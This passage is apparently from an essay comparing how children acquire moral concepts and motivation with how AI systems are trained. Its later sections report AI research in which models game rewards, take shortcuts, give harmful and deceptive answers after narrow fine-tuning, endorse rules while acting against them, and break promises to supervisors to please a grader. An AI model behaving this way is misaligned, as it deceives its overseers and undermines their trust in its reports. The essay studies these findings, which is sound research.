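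Brain damage in adulthood also affects moral judgment. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients more readily approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several. They also tend to judge acts by the outcome and neglect the intention, so they are more lenient toward someone who tries to hurt another person and fails. Lloyd and colleagues describe another study in which 28 people with widespread brain injuries, mostly from adulthood, took a version of Turiel's task. The participants found moral rules easier to break than social ones. The effects of early and late damage therefore differ in degree.

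It also has explanations unrelated to learning to care. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that other parts of the brain need an intact ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally. A small early injury would then do damage far beyond the injured spot. Besides their moral problems, Anderson's two patients failed to learn from repeated losses in a gambling game and did badly on a puzzle that requires planning. Someone who can't learn from the consequences of an act will find it hard to learn many things, including right and wrong.

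The evidence also comes from very few patients. Anderson's conclusions about early injury rest on two people, and the man's damage was on one side of the brain and extended well beyond the ventromedial region. Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied eight, injured between infancy and late adolescence, so their comparison of ages depends on a few people in each group. Doctors are also more likely to refer someone with an old brain injury if that person behaves badly, so patients who had the same injury but grew up to behave well may never be studied.

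Studies of more common head injuries in adolescence have larger samples but less consistent results. In one study, 25 adolescents with mostly mild injuries reasoned as maturely as their peers. In another, only those with moderate or severe injuries fell behind. In a third, 43 injured adolescents fell behind as a group. In two of these studies, the injured adolescents differed from their peers more in how well they justified their decisions than in what they decided. They may have known what to do without being able to explain why, which would again be a problem with reasoning more than with having the concept.

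### Do psychopaths make moral judgments?

Externalists have long cited psychopaths as real-life amoralists. Internalists answer that psychopaths only repeat what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can say which acts are sins.

In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar objects that both sides start from a definition of moral judgment that favors their own view. He suggests treating moral judgment as a natural kind, whose features researchers discover, as chemists discovered what gold is. He takes these features from research on the moral/conventional distinction. People who judge an act morally wrong treat it as serious, wrong in other places too, wrong whatever an authority says, and objectively wrong.

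Kumar argues that, by this standard, psychopaths have an impaired but partial capacity for moral judgment, so they are not a counterexample to internalism. But he doesn't think this rescues internalism, because internalism can't explain psychopaths' moral deficits. Blair's theory at least offers an explanation, in which a weak reaction to others' distress damages both judgment and motivation.

Kumar's approach is better than arguing over a definition, and it fits the evidence on callous boys, who differ from their peers in degree. Whether psychopaths meet his standard depends on which studies one trusts. If Blair's 1995 result is right, they have difficulty telling moral rules from other rules. If the forced-choice experiment is a better guide, many of them meet the standard well enough, and internalists have to show that they have some moral motivation.

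Psychopathic offenders might still have some motivation to avoid acts they judge wrong. Studies of psychopathy report less guilt, weaker reactions to distress and more crime, but these are all differences of degree. None of the studies tested whether a psychopathic offender who judges an act wrong would give up something trivial to avoid doing it. Internalism requires only slight motivation of that kind, which a long criminal record doesn't rule out.

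## Theories and computer models of how a child could learn values

Blair explains how a child learns not to hit from a victim's tears, but his account covers only harm. Pope and Turner intend shard theory to explain every kind of value, from a taste for juice to loyalty to a friend. Other researchers have built computer models of how a child might adopt a parent's values. They can remove one part of a model, such as an agent's stake in its partner's hunger, and see which behavior disappears.

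### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who likes juice. At first the baby grabs almost at random. Then it happens to grab a juice pouch and gets some juice in its mouth, and the sweetness sets off an inborn reward.

The reward triggers *credit assignment*, in which the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the reward. The baby is then more likely to grab a pouch the next time it sees one within reach. So far this is little more than a reflex that works in one situation.

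Meanwhile, the baby is building a model of the world. According to CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Pope and Turner start from both reinforcement learning and predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its errors, whether or not the baby gets juice. The baby learns that a pouch still exists when it is out of sight, and roughly where pouches usually are. It can now get juice by turning around, crawling, or thinking about where a pouch might be, and reward strengthens those steps too.

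The result is a "juice shard", a lasting influence on the baby's choices. When juice might be available, the shard favors plans that, according to the baby's model of the world, lead to juice. Other shards favor other plans, and Pope and Turner describe this competition as bidding. Neuroscientists describe a similar competition in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain each promote one behavior, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum selects the behavior with the strongest bid.

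The shard refers to juice rather than reward because the reward strengthened thoughts about juice pouches. The baby doesn't know that it has a reward circuit. If kindness develops in the same way, a person can care about a friend for the friend's sake, even though pleasant feelings first taught him to.

### Comforting a friend

Suppose a two-year-old boy sees a friend crying and gives her his teddy bear, and she stops crying and smiles. If something in this outcome is rewarding, credit assignment strengthens both the thought that she is sad and the act of offering the bear. Over many episodes, he learns who wants a bear and who would rather be left alone. Eventually, when he sees a sad friend, he is inclined to do whatever he expects will help her.

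This explanation depends on the friend's relief being rewarding before the boy has learned to care about it. Shard theory doesn't specify which inborn signal makes it rewarding. If smiles are the reward, he could get them more easily by clowning for a child who is already happy. If crying is unpleasant to hear, he could leave the room. If the reward is an adult's praise, he would learn to help when adults are watching. A signal that responded to the friend's own state would better explain how he learns to care about her, but it would amount to a simple form of empathic concern, which is much of what the theory is meant to explain.

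Concern of this kind may be present very early. In Jerusalem, infants looked concerned at three months, before any of them had tried to help anyone, so they can't have learned to look concerned by being rewarded for helping.

The boy must also have been thinking about his friend when he was rewarded. Critics worry that a learner that tricks people into praising it will learn to deceive them. Defenders of shard theory reply that a reward doesn't strengthen deception merely because the rewarded act deceived someone, since the effect depends on which thoughts produced the act. That reply is fair, but it implies that the outcome is harder to predict. Two children hugged for the same act could learn different values, and a parent can't see which thoughts the hug strengthened.

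Even if all this goes well, the boy learns to care about his friend and learns some facts about what soothes her, but he doesn't yet learn that making her cry is wrong.

### Agents that feel each other's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulated agents to test whether knowing about another's need is enough to make an agent share food. They based the setup on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food shares it through a mesh with one that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it eats. Only one agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner.

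The possessor's *drive* measures how far it is from the state it needs to be in, and anything that lowers the drive is rewarding. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In some versions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

A hungry possessor that eats lowers its drive by about 2.9, and one that feeds a hungry partner lowers it by about 1.5.

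Possessors without this coupling had no stake in the partner's welfare and hardly ever shared food, even when they could observe the partner's energy. Coupled possessors that couldn't observe it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Only possessors that were coupled and could observe the partner's energy learned to pass food selectively when that energy was low.

The first result follows from the design. As Yoshida and Man point out, eating is always the best choice for a possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy, so no amount of learning could have made it share. They also chose the weight of 0.5 themselves. The simulation shows that something must make another's relief rewarding, but not that children are born with such a coupling.

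In another version, the possessor couldn't observe its partner's energy and had to infer it from the partner's expression, as a child reads a face. It learned how its own expressions matched its own energy, then applied the same rule to its partner. This suggests a way around Pope and Turner's problem of how genes could connect a reward to a learned concept. If a child uses the signal for its own pain to recognize pain in others, genes could attach the reward to that signal, which is there from the start.

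### Inferring a parent's values, then adopting them

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, separate learning what other people value from coming to value it oneself. In their model, a person's values are a set of weights on other people's welfare. The utility of an outcome is:

U = (1 − γ) × R(self) + γ × Σⱼ α(j) × R(j)

Here R is a person's welfare, γ is how much the decision-maker counts other people at all, and α(j) is the weight on a particular person j. To avoid needing a separate rule for everyone, the model derives α from general principles:

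α(j) = φ(j) + the sum of the weights w(p) of every principle p that applies to j

The principles cover oneself, kin, one's group, everyone, people with whom one exchanges favors, and members of a wider cooperative community. The value of γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself. The term φ stands for any attachment that the principles don't explain, such as a baby's attachment to its mother.

People in the model usually choose the option with the higher utility, but not always. The probability of an act a is:

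P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

The sum runs over all available acts, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Suppose a mother can give up 2 units of welfare to bring a stranger 10. She puts a weight of 0.4 on herself, 0.2 on kin and 0.4 on everyone. Her utility is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6 if she gives and 0 if she does nothing. If β is 1, she gives 83% of the time. A more selfish mother, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, gets a utility of −1.4 from giving and gives 20% of the time.

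A daughter at first thinks her mother is equally likely to be either kind, then sees her give once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her mother is the generous kind rises from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.20), or about 81%. Because the daughter has learned about her mother's principles and not just one act, she can also predict how her mother will treat people neither of them has met.

None of this changes what the daughter would do. If her own weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, she expects her mother to give 83% of the time but gives only 20% of the time herself. The Boston children who said they should share half of their stickers but kept most of them were in a similar position.

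Her own values change in a separate step, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call *external alignment*. The learner chooses the weights w that maximize:

−Σᵢ α(i) × Σₚ [w(p) − wᵢ(p)]²

The inner sum measures how far the learner's weights are from person i's, and the outer sum counts that distance more for people the learner cares about. The best weights are an average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to how much the learner values them. Suppose the daughter values her mother at 0.9 and a friend at 0.3, and that the mother's weight on people in general is 0.4 and the friend's is 0. The daughter's weight on people in general becomes (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0) / 1.2 = 0.3. But if she valued nobody, every α would be 0 and all sets of weights would score the same, so she would have no reason to adopt her mother's values even if she knew them perfectly.

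A second process, *internal alignment*, adjusts the weights to fit the learner's attachments:

−Σᵢ [α(i) − Σₚ w(p) × f(p, i)]²

Here f is 1 if principle p applies to person i and 0 otherwise. The learner tries to close the gap between how much she values each person and how much her principles imply she should. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave he was raised to disregard. He can reduce the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his own group, which also benefits people other than Jim.

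Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups. Learners saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by their own relatives and group, and soon inferred those people's weights but stayed unsure about the other group's. Strongly attached learners copied their caregiver, while weakly attached ones moved toward their group's average. When a quarter of learners in each generation also grew attached to someone at random, a society that had favored kin and group came to favor broader principles within three generations. When they grew attached mostly to people they often met, the same change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change.

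The model fits Kochanska's finding that children who enjoyed their mother's company were more likely to keep her rules. It also predicts that a scolding from someone the child loves will change the child's values more than the same scolding from a stranger, because it reveals the values of a person the child wants to resemble. But the researchers set the attachments by hand and assume that people are by nature ready to give others some weight. So the model explains how a child who already cares about someone acquires more values, but not how the child first comes to care. It also leaves out rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as a rule never to lie.

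### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models a learner that learns from approval rather than by inferring anyone's values, and examines why good behavior should outlast the approval. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its total reward, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches a green square. A four-step trip to the square therefore earns a net 0.22 while the caregiver is there and loses 0.18 once the caregiver has gone.

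An ordinary reinforcement learner mastered the task, but its performance fell rapidly to zero after the caregiver left halfway through training. This is a problem for any theory in which reward creates lasting values. A baby keeps liking juice because juice stays sweet, but parents don't go on praising their grown children for sharing.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is to add a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward. When the caregiver is absent, its prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

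U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is reward from the environment (here, the penalty for moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the agent's internal prediction of the caregiver's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent performed as well after its caregiver left as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new things alone. After training with one obstacle, it practiced on grids with five, guided only by its internal reward, and did nearly as well as an agent that still received the real reward.

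In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. The agent learned to clear the way and, with the internal reward, kept doing so after the caregiver left.

Internalization could also be incomplete. When the researchers trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, its predictions were inconsistent. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward went up while the number of goals it reached went down. In one case, the faulty internal reward led it to move in loops without ever reaching the square. A child might similarly learn that saying sorry earns approval, and feel virtuous for saying it often without ever making amends.

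This agent seems to pursue reward itself, while the baby in shard theory pursues juice. They differ because the agent keeps learning from the faulty signal until its behavior fits that signal. Shard theory could allow for this, since later rewards also shape a person's values, but it would then need to explain why some values survive long periods without being rewarded.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their caregiver gives unnaturally simple feedback. A parent would more naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, but then the agent would learn that moving boulders was the goal. Children presumably avoid this mistake by working out what their parents are praising them for. That would be a reason to expect explanations such as "look, she's crying" to teach more than praise or scolding alone.

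The model has no moral concepts in the sense that Turiel and Smetana test for. Its agent learns to help another player in the same way that it learns to reach a green square, and it does not distinguish helping, as a moral matter, from reaching the square, as an arbitrary rule. The model explains how a child could internalize any standard.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Same timing | Shared source | Separability |
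|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Not required, since a child can learn a fact long before rewards make it matter | Yes, although the child also learns much without reward | Possible, since later experience can weaken a value and leave the knowledge |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | No, because the child infers other people's values before adopting them | Partly, because adopting values also takes attachment | Yes, because a child without attachments could understand values and adopt none |
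| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes, because the same feedback trains behavior and the prediction of approval together | Yes | Only if predicted approval stops acting as a reward |

The two-step model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues best fits children who endorse fair sharing years before they practice it, although it doesn't specify how long the second step should take. It also allows for a psychopath who understands other people's values well. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model could account for both cases only with an added assumption, such as that a child can predict approval accurately but be little influenced by the prediction. Neither model explains why Kochanska's fearful and fearless children responded differently to the same discipline. Shard theory can explain this if the same rebuke is more unpleasant for one child than for another.

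### Is shard theory good neuroscience?

Pope and Turner's theory relies heavily on conditioning, in which rewards and punishments change how people react. Critics object that conditioning is only one of several kinds of learning. Psychologists distinguish *declarative* memory, which holds what a person can put into words, from *nondeclarative* memory, which includes skills, habits and conditioned responses. People can come to want something they have no concept of, and they can also learn a concept without being rewarded.

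This objection bears on whether moral concepts and moral motivation have a shared source. If one brain system stores the knowledge that hitting hurts and another stores the reluctance to hit, a single experience can change both systems or only one. Shard theory allows for a change in only one, but it then predicts less about any particular child.

People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them. A girl can learn that stealing is wrong without ever stealing or being robbed. Shard theorists can say that such knowledge enters her model of the world and that rewards then determine how much it matters to her. But if most of what guides her long-term plans comes from what other people tell her, the juice pouch example is a poor guide to how she learned it.

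Critics also argue that shard theory neglects conscious control. A person can direct attention on purpose, and someone who reaches for a carton of juice can stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague. The theory does fit well with the results of one experiment, in which people searched for circles of certain colors, some of which earned them money. The colors that had earned money later drew their attention, especially in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward.

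In shard theory, shards influence a planner, and a shard for staying healthy can steer a person away from the candy store before the candy shard becomes active. Shard theorists expect such far-sighted shards to gain power over the others. The critics reply that people wouldn't need diets if that reliably happened. Both views are compatible with a child who resolves to share and then doesn't, but we can't use either to predict how often that will happen.

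Shard theorists expect a learner's values to depend a lot on its experiences and relatively little on its architecture. One objection is that a dog raised in a human family would not end up with human values. Pope and Turner can reasonably attribute the difference to the dog's weaker learning and different inborn rewards. But much of the explanation then depends on inborn rewards, and the theory leaves open which ones are involved in comforting a friend.

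*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, says the program aims to explain how reinforcement schedules relate to learned values in both people and artificial learners. For children, that would mean predicting which pattern of rewards produces which value. The juice story is plausible, but it includes no equations or numbers from which to derive such a prediction.

### Caring and the questions a person asks

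All of these accounts separate a person's model of the world from what the person wants. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the two can't be cleanly separated in humans, because people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options.

Masha grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters, and she feels no guilt about it. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, rather than whether to have something spicy, and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly holds her old values.

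Aronowitz counts such divisions as part of valuing, not merely a reflection of past or present values, because they help determine what a person does and don't simply follow from the person's current goals. Aronowitz accepts that the divisions merely reflect values in a simple robot whose designer gives it a goal, such as getting out of a hedge maze, and then picks the most efficient map for that goal. Anyone who knew the robot's goal, surroundings and limits could work out the map. But people's divisions also come from habit, language and culture. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers marked a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers tended not to, in line with how the two languages describe motion. The argument doesn't apply to an ideal agent with unlimited time to consider every possibility.

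Aronowitz's other example is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating would protect birds far better. If he keeps overlooking what matters to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, although one could explain this one choice as bad planning by someone who cares fully about birds. The same could apply to a boy who sees a toy in another child's hands and thinks only about how to get it. He may know that she is using it and still never consider that when deciding what to do.

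Moral concepts could still be separable from moral motivation. As Aronowitz notes, a person can have a concept and fail to use it in setting up a decision, and the interviews with children test only whether they have it. A person can also divide the world along moral lines without caring. A bully who sorts his classmates into those who cry easily and those who hit back pays close attention to other children's distress, but uses it to choose his victims.

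The argument does suggest another reason why children judge better than they behave. An interviewer who asks whether taking the toy was wrong has already raised the moral question, and nobody raises it when the child is alone with the toy. But raising the question may not be enough to improve behavior at that age, since Lee and Song's preschoolers gave no more when told to share as they should.

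## Trained networks: where the comparison with children holds and where it fails

A language model can explain why hitting is wrong better than a four-year-old can, but as with a child, its explanation is a poor guide to how it will act. AI researchers are interested in Pope and Turner's account of human values partly because they want to know whether a network that learns what people value will act on those values. How much they can learn from studies of children depends on how closely training a network resembles growing up.

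### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue many kinds of text, including sermons and ransom notes. *Midtraining* continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then, usually, applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often another program, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

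Most of a language model's training is pretraining on text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on 550 billion tokens of text, then post-trained it on about 4 billion tokens of conversations. Leading developers now also add large and growing amounts of reinforcement learning.

Some developers also write down the values they want. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how the AI company Anthropic has used a "constitution" since 2022. The model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, such as not encouraging violence, and the company trains it on the results. The constitution is an input to training, so, like a parent's rules, it doesn't guarantee the conduct it describes.

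### Moral words before moral conduct

A model learns moral distinctions during pretraining, before developers have done much to shape its conduct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, looking for patterns of internal activity that marked text about each of five moral themes, such as harm or fairness. It found a pattern for every theme in every base model, and post-training altered these existing patterns. However, the weakest patterns may have sorted texts only slightly better than chance.

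Recognizing that a text is about harm is also different from having the concept of wrong. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that a model's internal pattern for a moral dilemma partly combines its patterns for the conflicting values. The paper concludes that models represent the tension between the values rather than a settled verdict.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) came closer to testing moral judgment. It used a method that extracts a base model's most coherent set of answers to moral questions, without any human answers to learn from. On two standard collections of questions, these answers were more accurate than those that base models or chatbots gave when prompted. So something like moral judgment is present before post-training, although a network that has learned to predict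 people's writing will also predict their moral verdicts.

Children learn in nearly the opposite order, showing concern for others well before they make their first known moral judgments. When a parent explains that a push made another child cry, the child who pushed already feels something about the crying, as Hoffman's and Blair's theories require. A base model has learned from many sentences like the parent's, but it had no earlier concern for others that those sentences could build on.

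This order weakens any inference from children to networks. Even if the evidence showed that children learn what is wrong and come to care about it through the same experiences, those experiences might motivate them only because of their early concern. A network without that concern could then go through the nearest equivalent and acquire only the concept.

Pretraining is arguably more like evolution than childhood, which would make the base model like a newborn with inherited dispositions. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies the dispositions that a model brings to heavy reinforcement learning, which can strengthen whichever are already strong. The comparison with evolution makes it less strange that a network acquires moral concepts before moral motivation, but the starting points still differ. A newborn has no moral vocabulary, while a base model has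 a large one and can imitate both virtuous and dishonest people.

### Reward, bodies and relationships

When a child does something kind and her friend hugs her, she may learn something about the friend and be rewarded at the same moment. Pretraining doesn't reward conduct, and the network learns by predicting the next word whether the text describes a murder or a rescue. Developers choose the rewards for conduct and add them later, whereas parents don't choose a child's inborn rewards.

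A language model also has no body that can go hungry. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents at least had an energy level to maintain. But giving an agent needs doesn't guarantee that it will do anything useful to meet them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that were rewarded for satisfying built-in needs but could also reset those needs with an easy action. They learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. The researchers then searched automatically for a better reward, but when they added a free reset, the agents did worse than agents without any built-in needs. Children can't reset their hunger, but a child who dislikes the sound of crying can take a similar shortcut by leaving the room instead of helping.

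The children Kochanska studied had years with the same mother, and those who enjoyed her company were more likely to keep her rules. A deployed language model usually talks to one stranger after another, and those conversations don't change its underlying network. Some researchers want to build AI that keeps learning, as a child does. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, for example, have founded a company to develop agents that learn continually from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

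### Agents that learn from reward from the start

An agent trained by reinforcement from the start is more like the baby with the juice pouch, because it learns how its world works while rewards shape what it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained such agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features were an important influence on the agents' behavior there.

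*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. This fits shard theory, since running to the right had led to the reward. The same problem can arise with children, since a parent who praises a boy for sharing may be strengthening a habit of sharing when adults are watching.

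These agents learn much as children do, but most have nobody to hurt and no moral concepts to acquire. Language models have moral concepts but acquire them differently from children. For now, researchers who want to study moral concepts and moral motivation in the same network have to use language models.

### Learning conduct from text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the first stage of training instead of leaving them all to fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues later asked whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. If most of that text describes machines that deceive their makers, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might also deceive its makers.

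Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most mentions of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved well (for one version) or badly (for the other). Each version then answered questions with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

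The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model that had seen little about AI, 51% for one given extra stories of bad behavior, and 9% for one given extra stories of good behavior. The stories of good behavior also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions that no document had covered. After identical post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given stories of good behavior.

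The same documents can therefore teach a model what a well-behaved AI does and lead it to choose the same way. This is some evidence that moral concepts and motivation share a source, but Tice and colleagues measured only the models' choices, not their moral understanding, so we can't tell whether the documents improved both. The models also chose between written answers, which is closer to an interview than to a sharing experiment. A base model that picks the honest option may only be predicting what the AI in the story would do.

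After post-training, the model that had seen extra bad behavior behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training can more easily correct bad behavior that a model represents clearly. A child who has heard a lot about stealing may likewise find it easier to understand what the rule against it forbids.

### Knowledge that outlasts the motive

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues measured both what a model knew about a standard and whether it acted on it. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a charter with seven rules or by maximizing profit. They midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers that follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers that maximize profit, with 190 million tokens in each set.

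The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones that clearly favored the opposite motive. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

| Midtraining documents | Choices that matched the documents, after neutral examples | After 2% opposing examples |
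|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximizing profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents taught the charter model the rules and gave it a tendency to follow them. A few opposing examples then removed most of that tendency, but the model could still recite the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Knowledge and motive had come from the same documents, yet the motive weakened while the knowledge remained, as seems to have happened in some of the men in the Munich study.

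Baines and colleagues also varied the price of following the charter. The model with neutral examples kept choosing the charter's ship as it became more expensive, but the model with 2% opposing examples stopped choosing it as the price rose. This resembles a sharing experiment in which children must give up more and more to share, except that the dispatcher spends someone else's money. The charter is also an invented set of rules, so the experiment is better evidence about internalizing a standard than about caring for anyone.

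The models learned less from descriptions of a rule than from examples of it. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the larger model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described those two rules instead of giving examples of them. A child who hears that sharing is good but never sees anyone share may also learn less than one who does.

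Other research suggests that the effects of early training last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a paper on instilling values through documents, cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is much more durable. Tice and colleagues also found lasting effects. The most likely reason their results differ from those of Baines and colleagues is that their post-training mostly concerned misuse and seldom contradicted the documents, whereas Baines and colleagues added examples that directly contradicted theirs. Tice and colleagues also used far more documents.

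### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects far removed from its training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. They also trained a comparison model on equally insecure code, but in each example the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned.

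That comparison matters more here than the main result. The effect of the training depended on what the act meant in context, which was possible only because the model could already distinguish sabotage from teaching to some degree. Concepts learned earlier seem to influence which dispositions later training strengthens. Shard theory similarly holds that the effect of a hug depends on what the child was thinking when he earned it.

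In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that a normally undesirable behavior is acceptable, so that it learns to follow instructions and not to cheat. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that such training may instead strengthen the tendency to seek reward and merely tie it to certain situations. Researchers can't yet predict which will happen. Parents who tell a child that bluffing is fine in a card game can't predict the result either, though children seem to distinguish bluffing in a game from lying elsewhere.

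Good behavior can spread as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of good conduct and significantly worse on three. Its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating at programming.

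These results suggest that models have fairly general dispositions. But across OpenAI's models, scores on different tests of good conduct correlated only about .11 on average, even weaker than the correlations Hartshorne and May found between different tests of children's honesty. Models and children can both have a general tendency toward good conduct that explains little of how they score on any one test.

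Emergent misalignment doesn't by itself show that moral concepts and motivation are separable. A model that gives harmful advice may still classify that advice as harmful, or training may have changed its judgments too. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same model's moral judgment, preferably with questions it can't answer correctly by repeating what people usually condemn.

### Recognizing harm and declining to help

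Researchers can also examine the inner workings of a model in more detail than those of a child. *HARC* (2026) examined how models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it. In Llama 3.1, the internal directions for the two differed most in the late layers, the last steps before the model produces a word. The researchers found the same general structure in five families of models.

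A model can therefore register that a request is harmful without being in the state that leads it to refuse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes later layers, which fits this account. Perhaps a model learns to recognize harm during pretraining, and post-training then connects that recognition to refusal.

The result supports the view that moral concepts and moral motivation are separable, but refusal is a poor measure of moral motivation. Developers train models to decline requests for many reasons, including legal and commercial ones, so a refusal may be closer to following a convention, such as a dress code, than to acting on a moral concern. Two directions in a model's activations can also be distinct and still influence each other. A better test would measure whether strengthening the model's representation of an act as harmful makes the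 model give up something else to avoid the act.

### Stated values and actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen and colleagues compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose in different cultural and social situations. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and only 0.653 for the best model. These models are old, and some of the mismatch may reflect confusion about the questions. A person who values both tradition and independence will also sometimes act against one of them.

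Newer experiments find the gap in more capable models and explain it more clearly. The charter model endorsed the charter in conversation while maximizing profit at work. Baines and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning and read the reasoning it wrote before choosing. It often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the profitable ship anyway. They compare their results with a study in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked normal in conversation.

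The Boston children who endorsed equal sharing but kept the stickers mostly explained their choice by saying what they wanted, and many had correctly predicted what they would do. A model's account of its own values can be wrong in a way that theirs wasn't, so interviews are weaker evidence of motivation for networks than for children.

### Siding with the grader

A model that behaves well in training may be doing what its developers want or what its grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents describing the reverse. They then gave each copy a task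 it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate, so the larger change was the drop to 9%. It could keep a promise, but did so mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

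Across 14 programming tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about things like quotation marks. This hardly seems a moral failing, but it suggests a general tendency to please the grader, which makes the result about promises easier to interpret.

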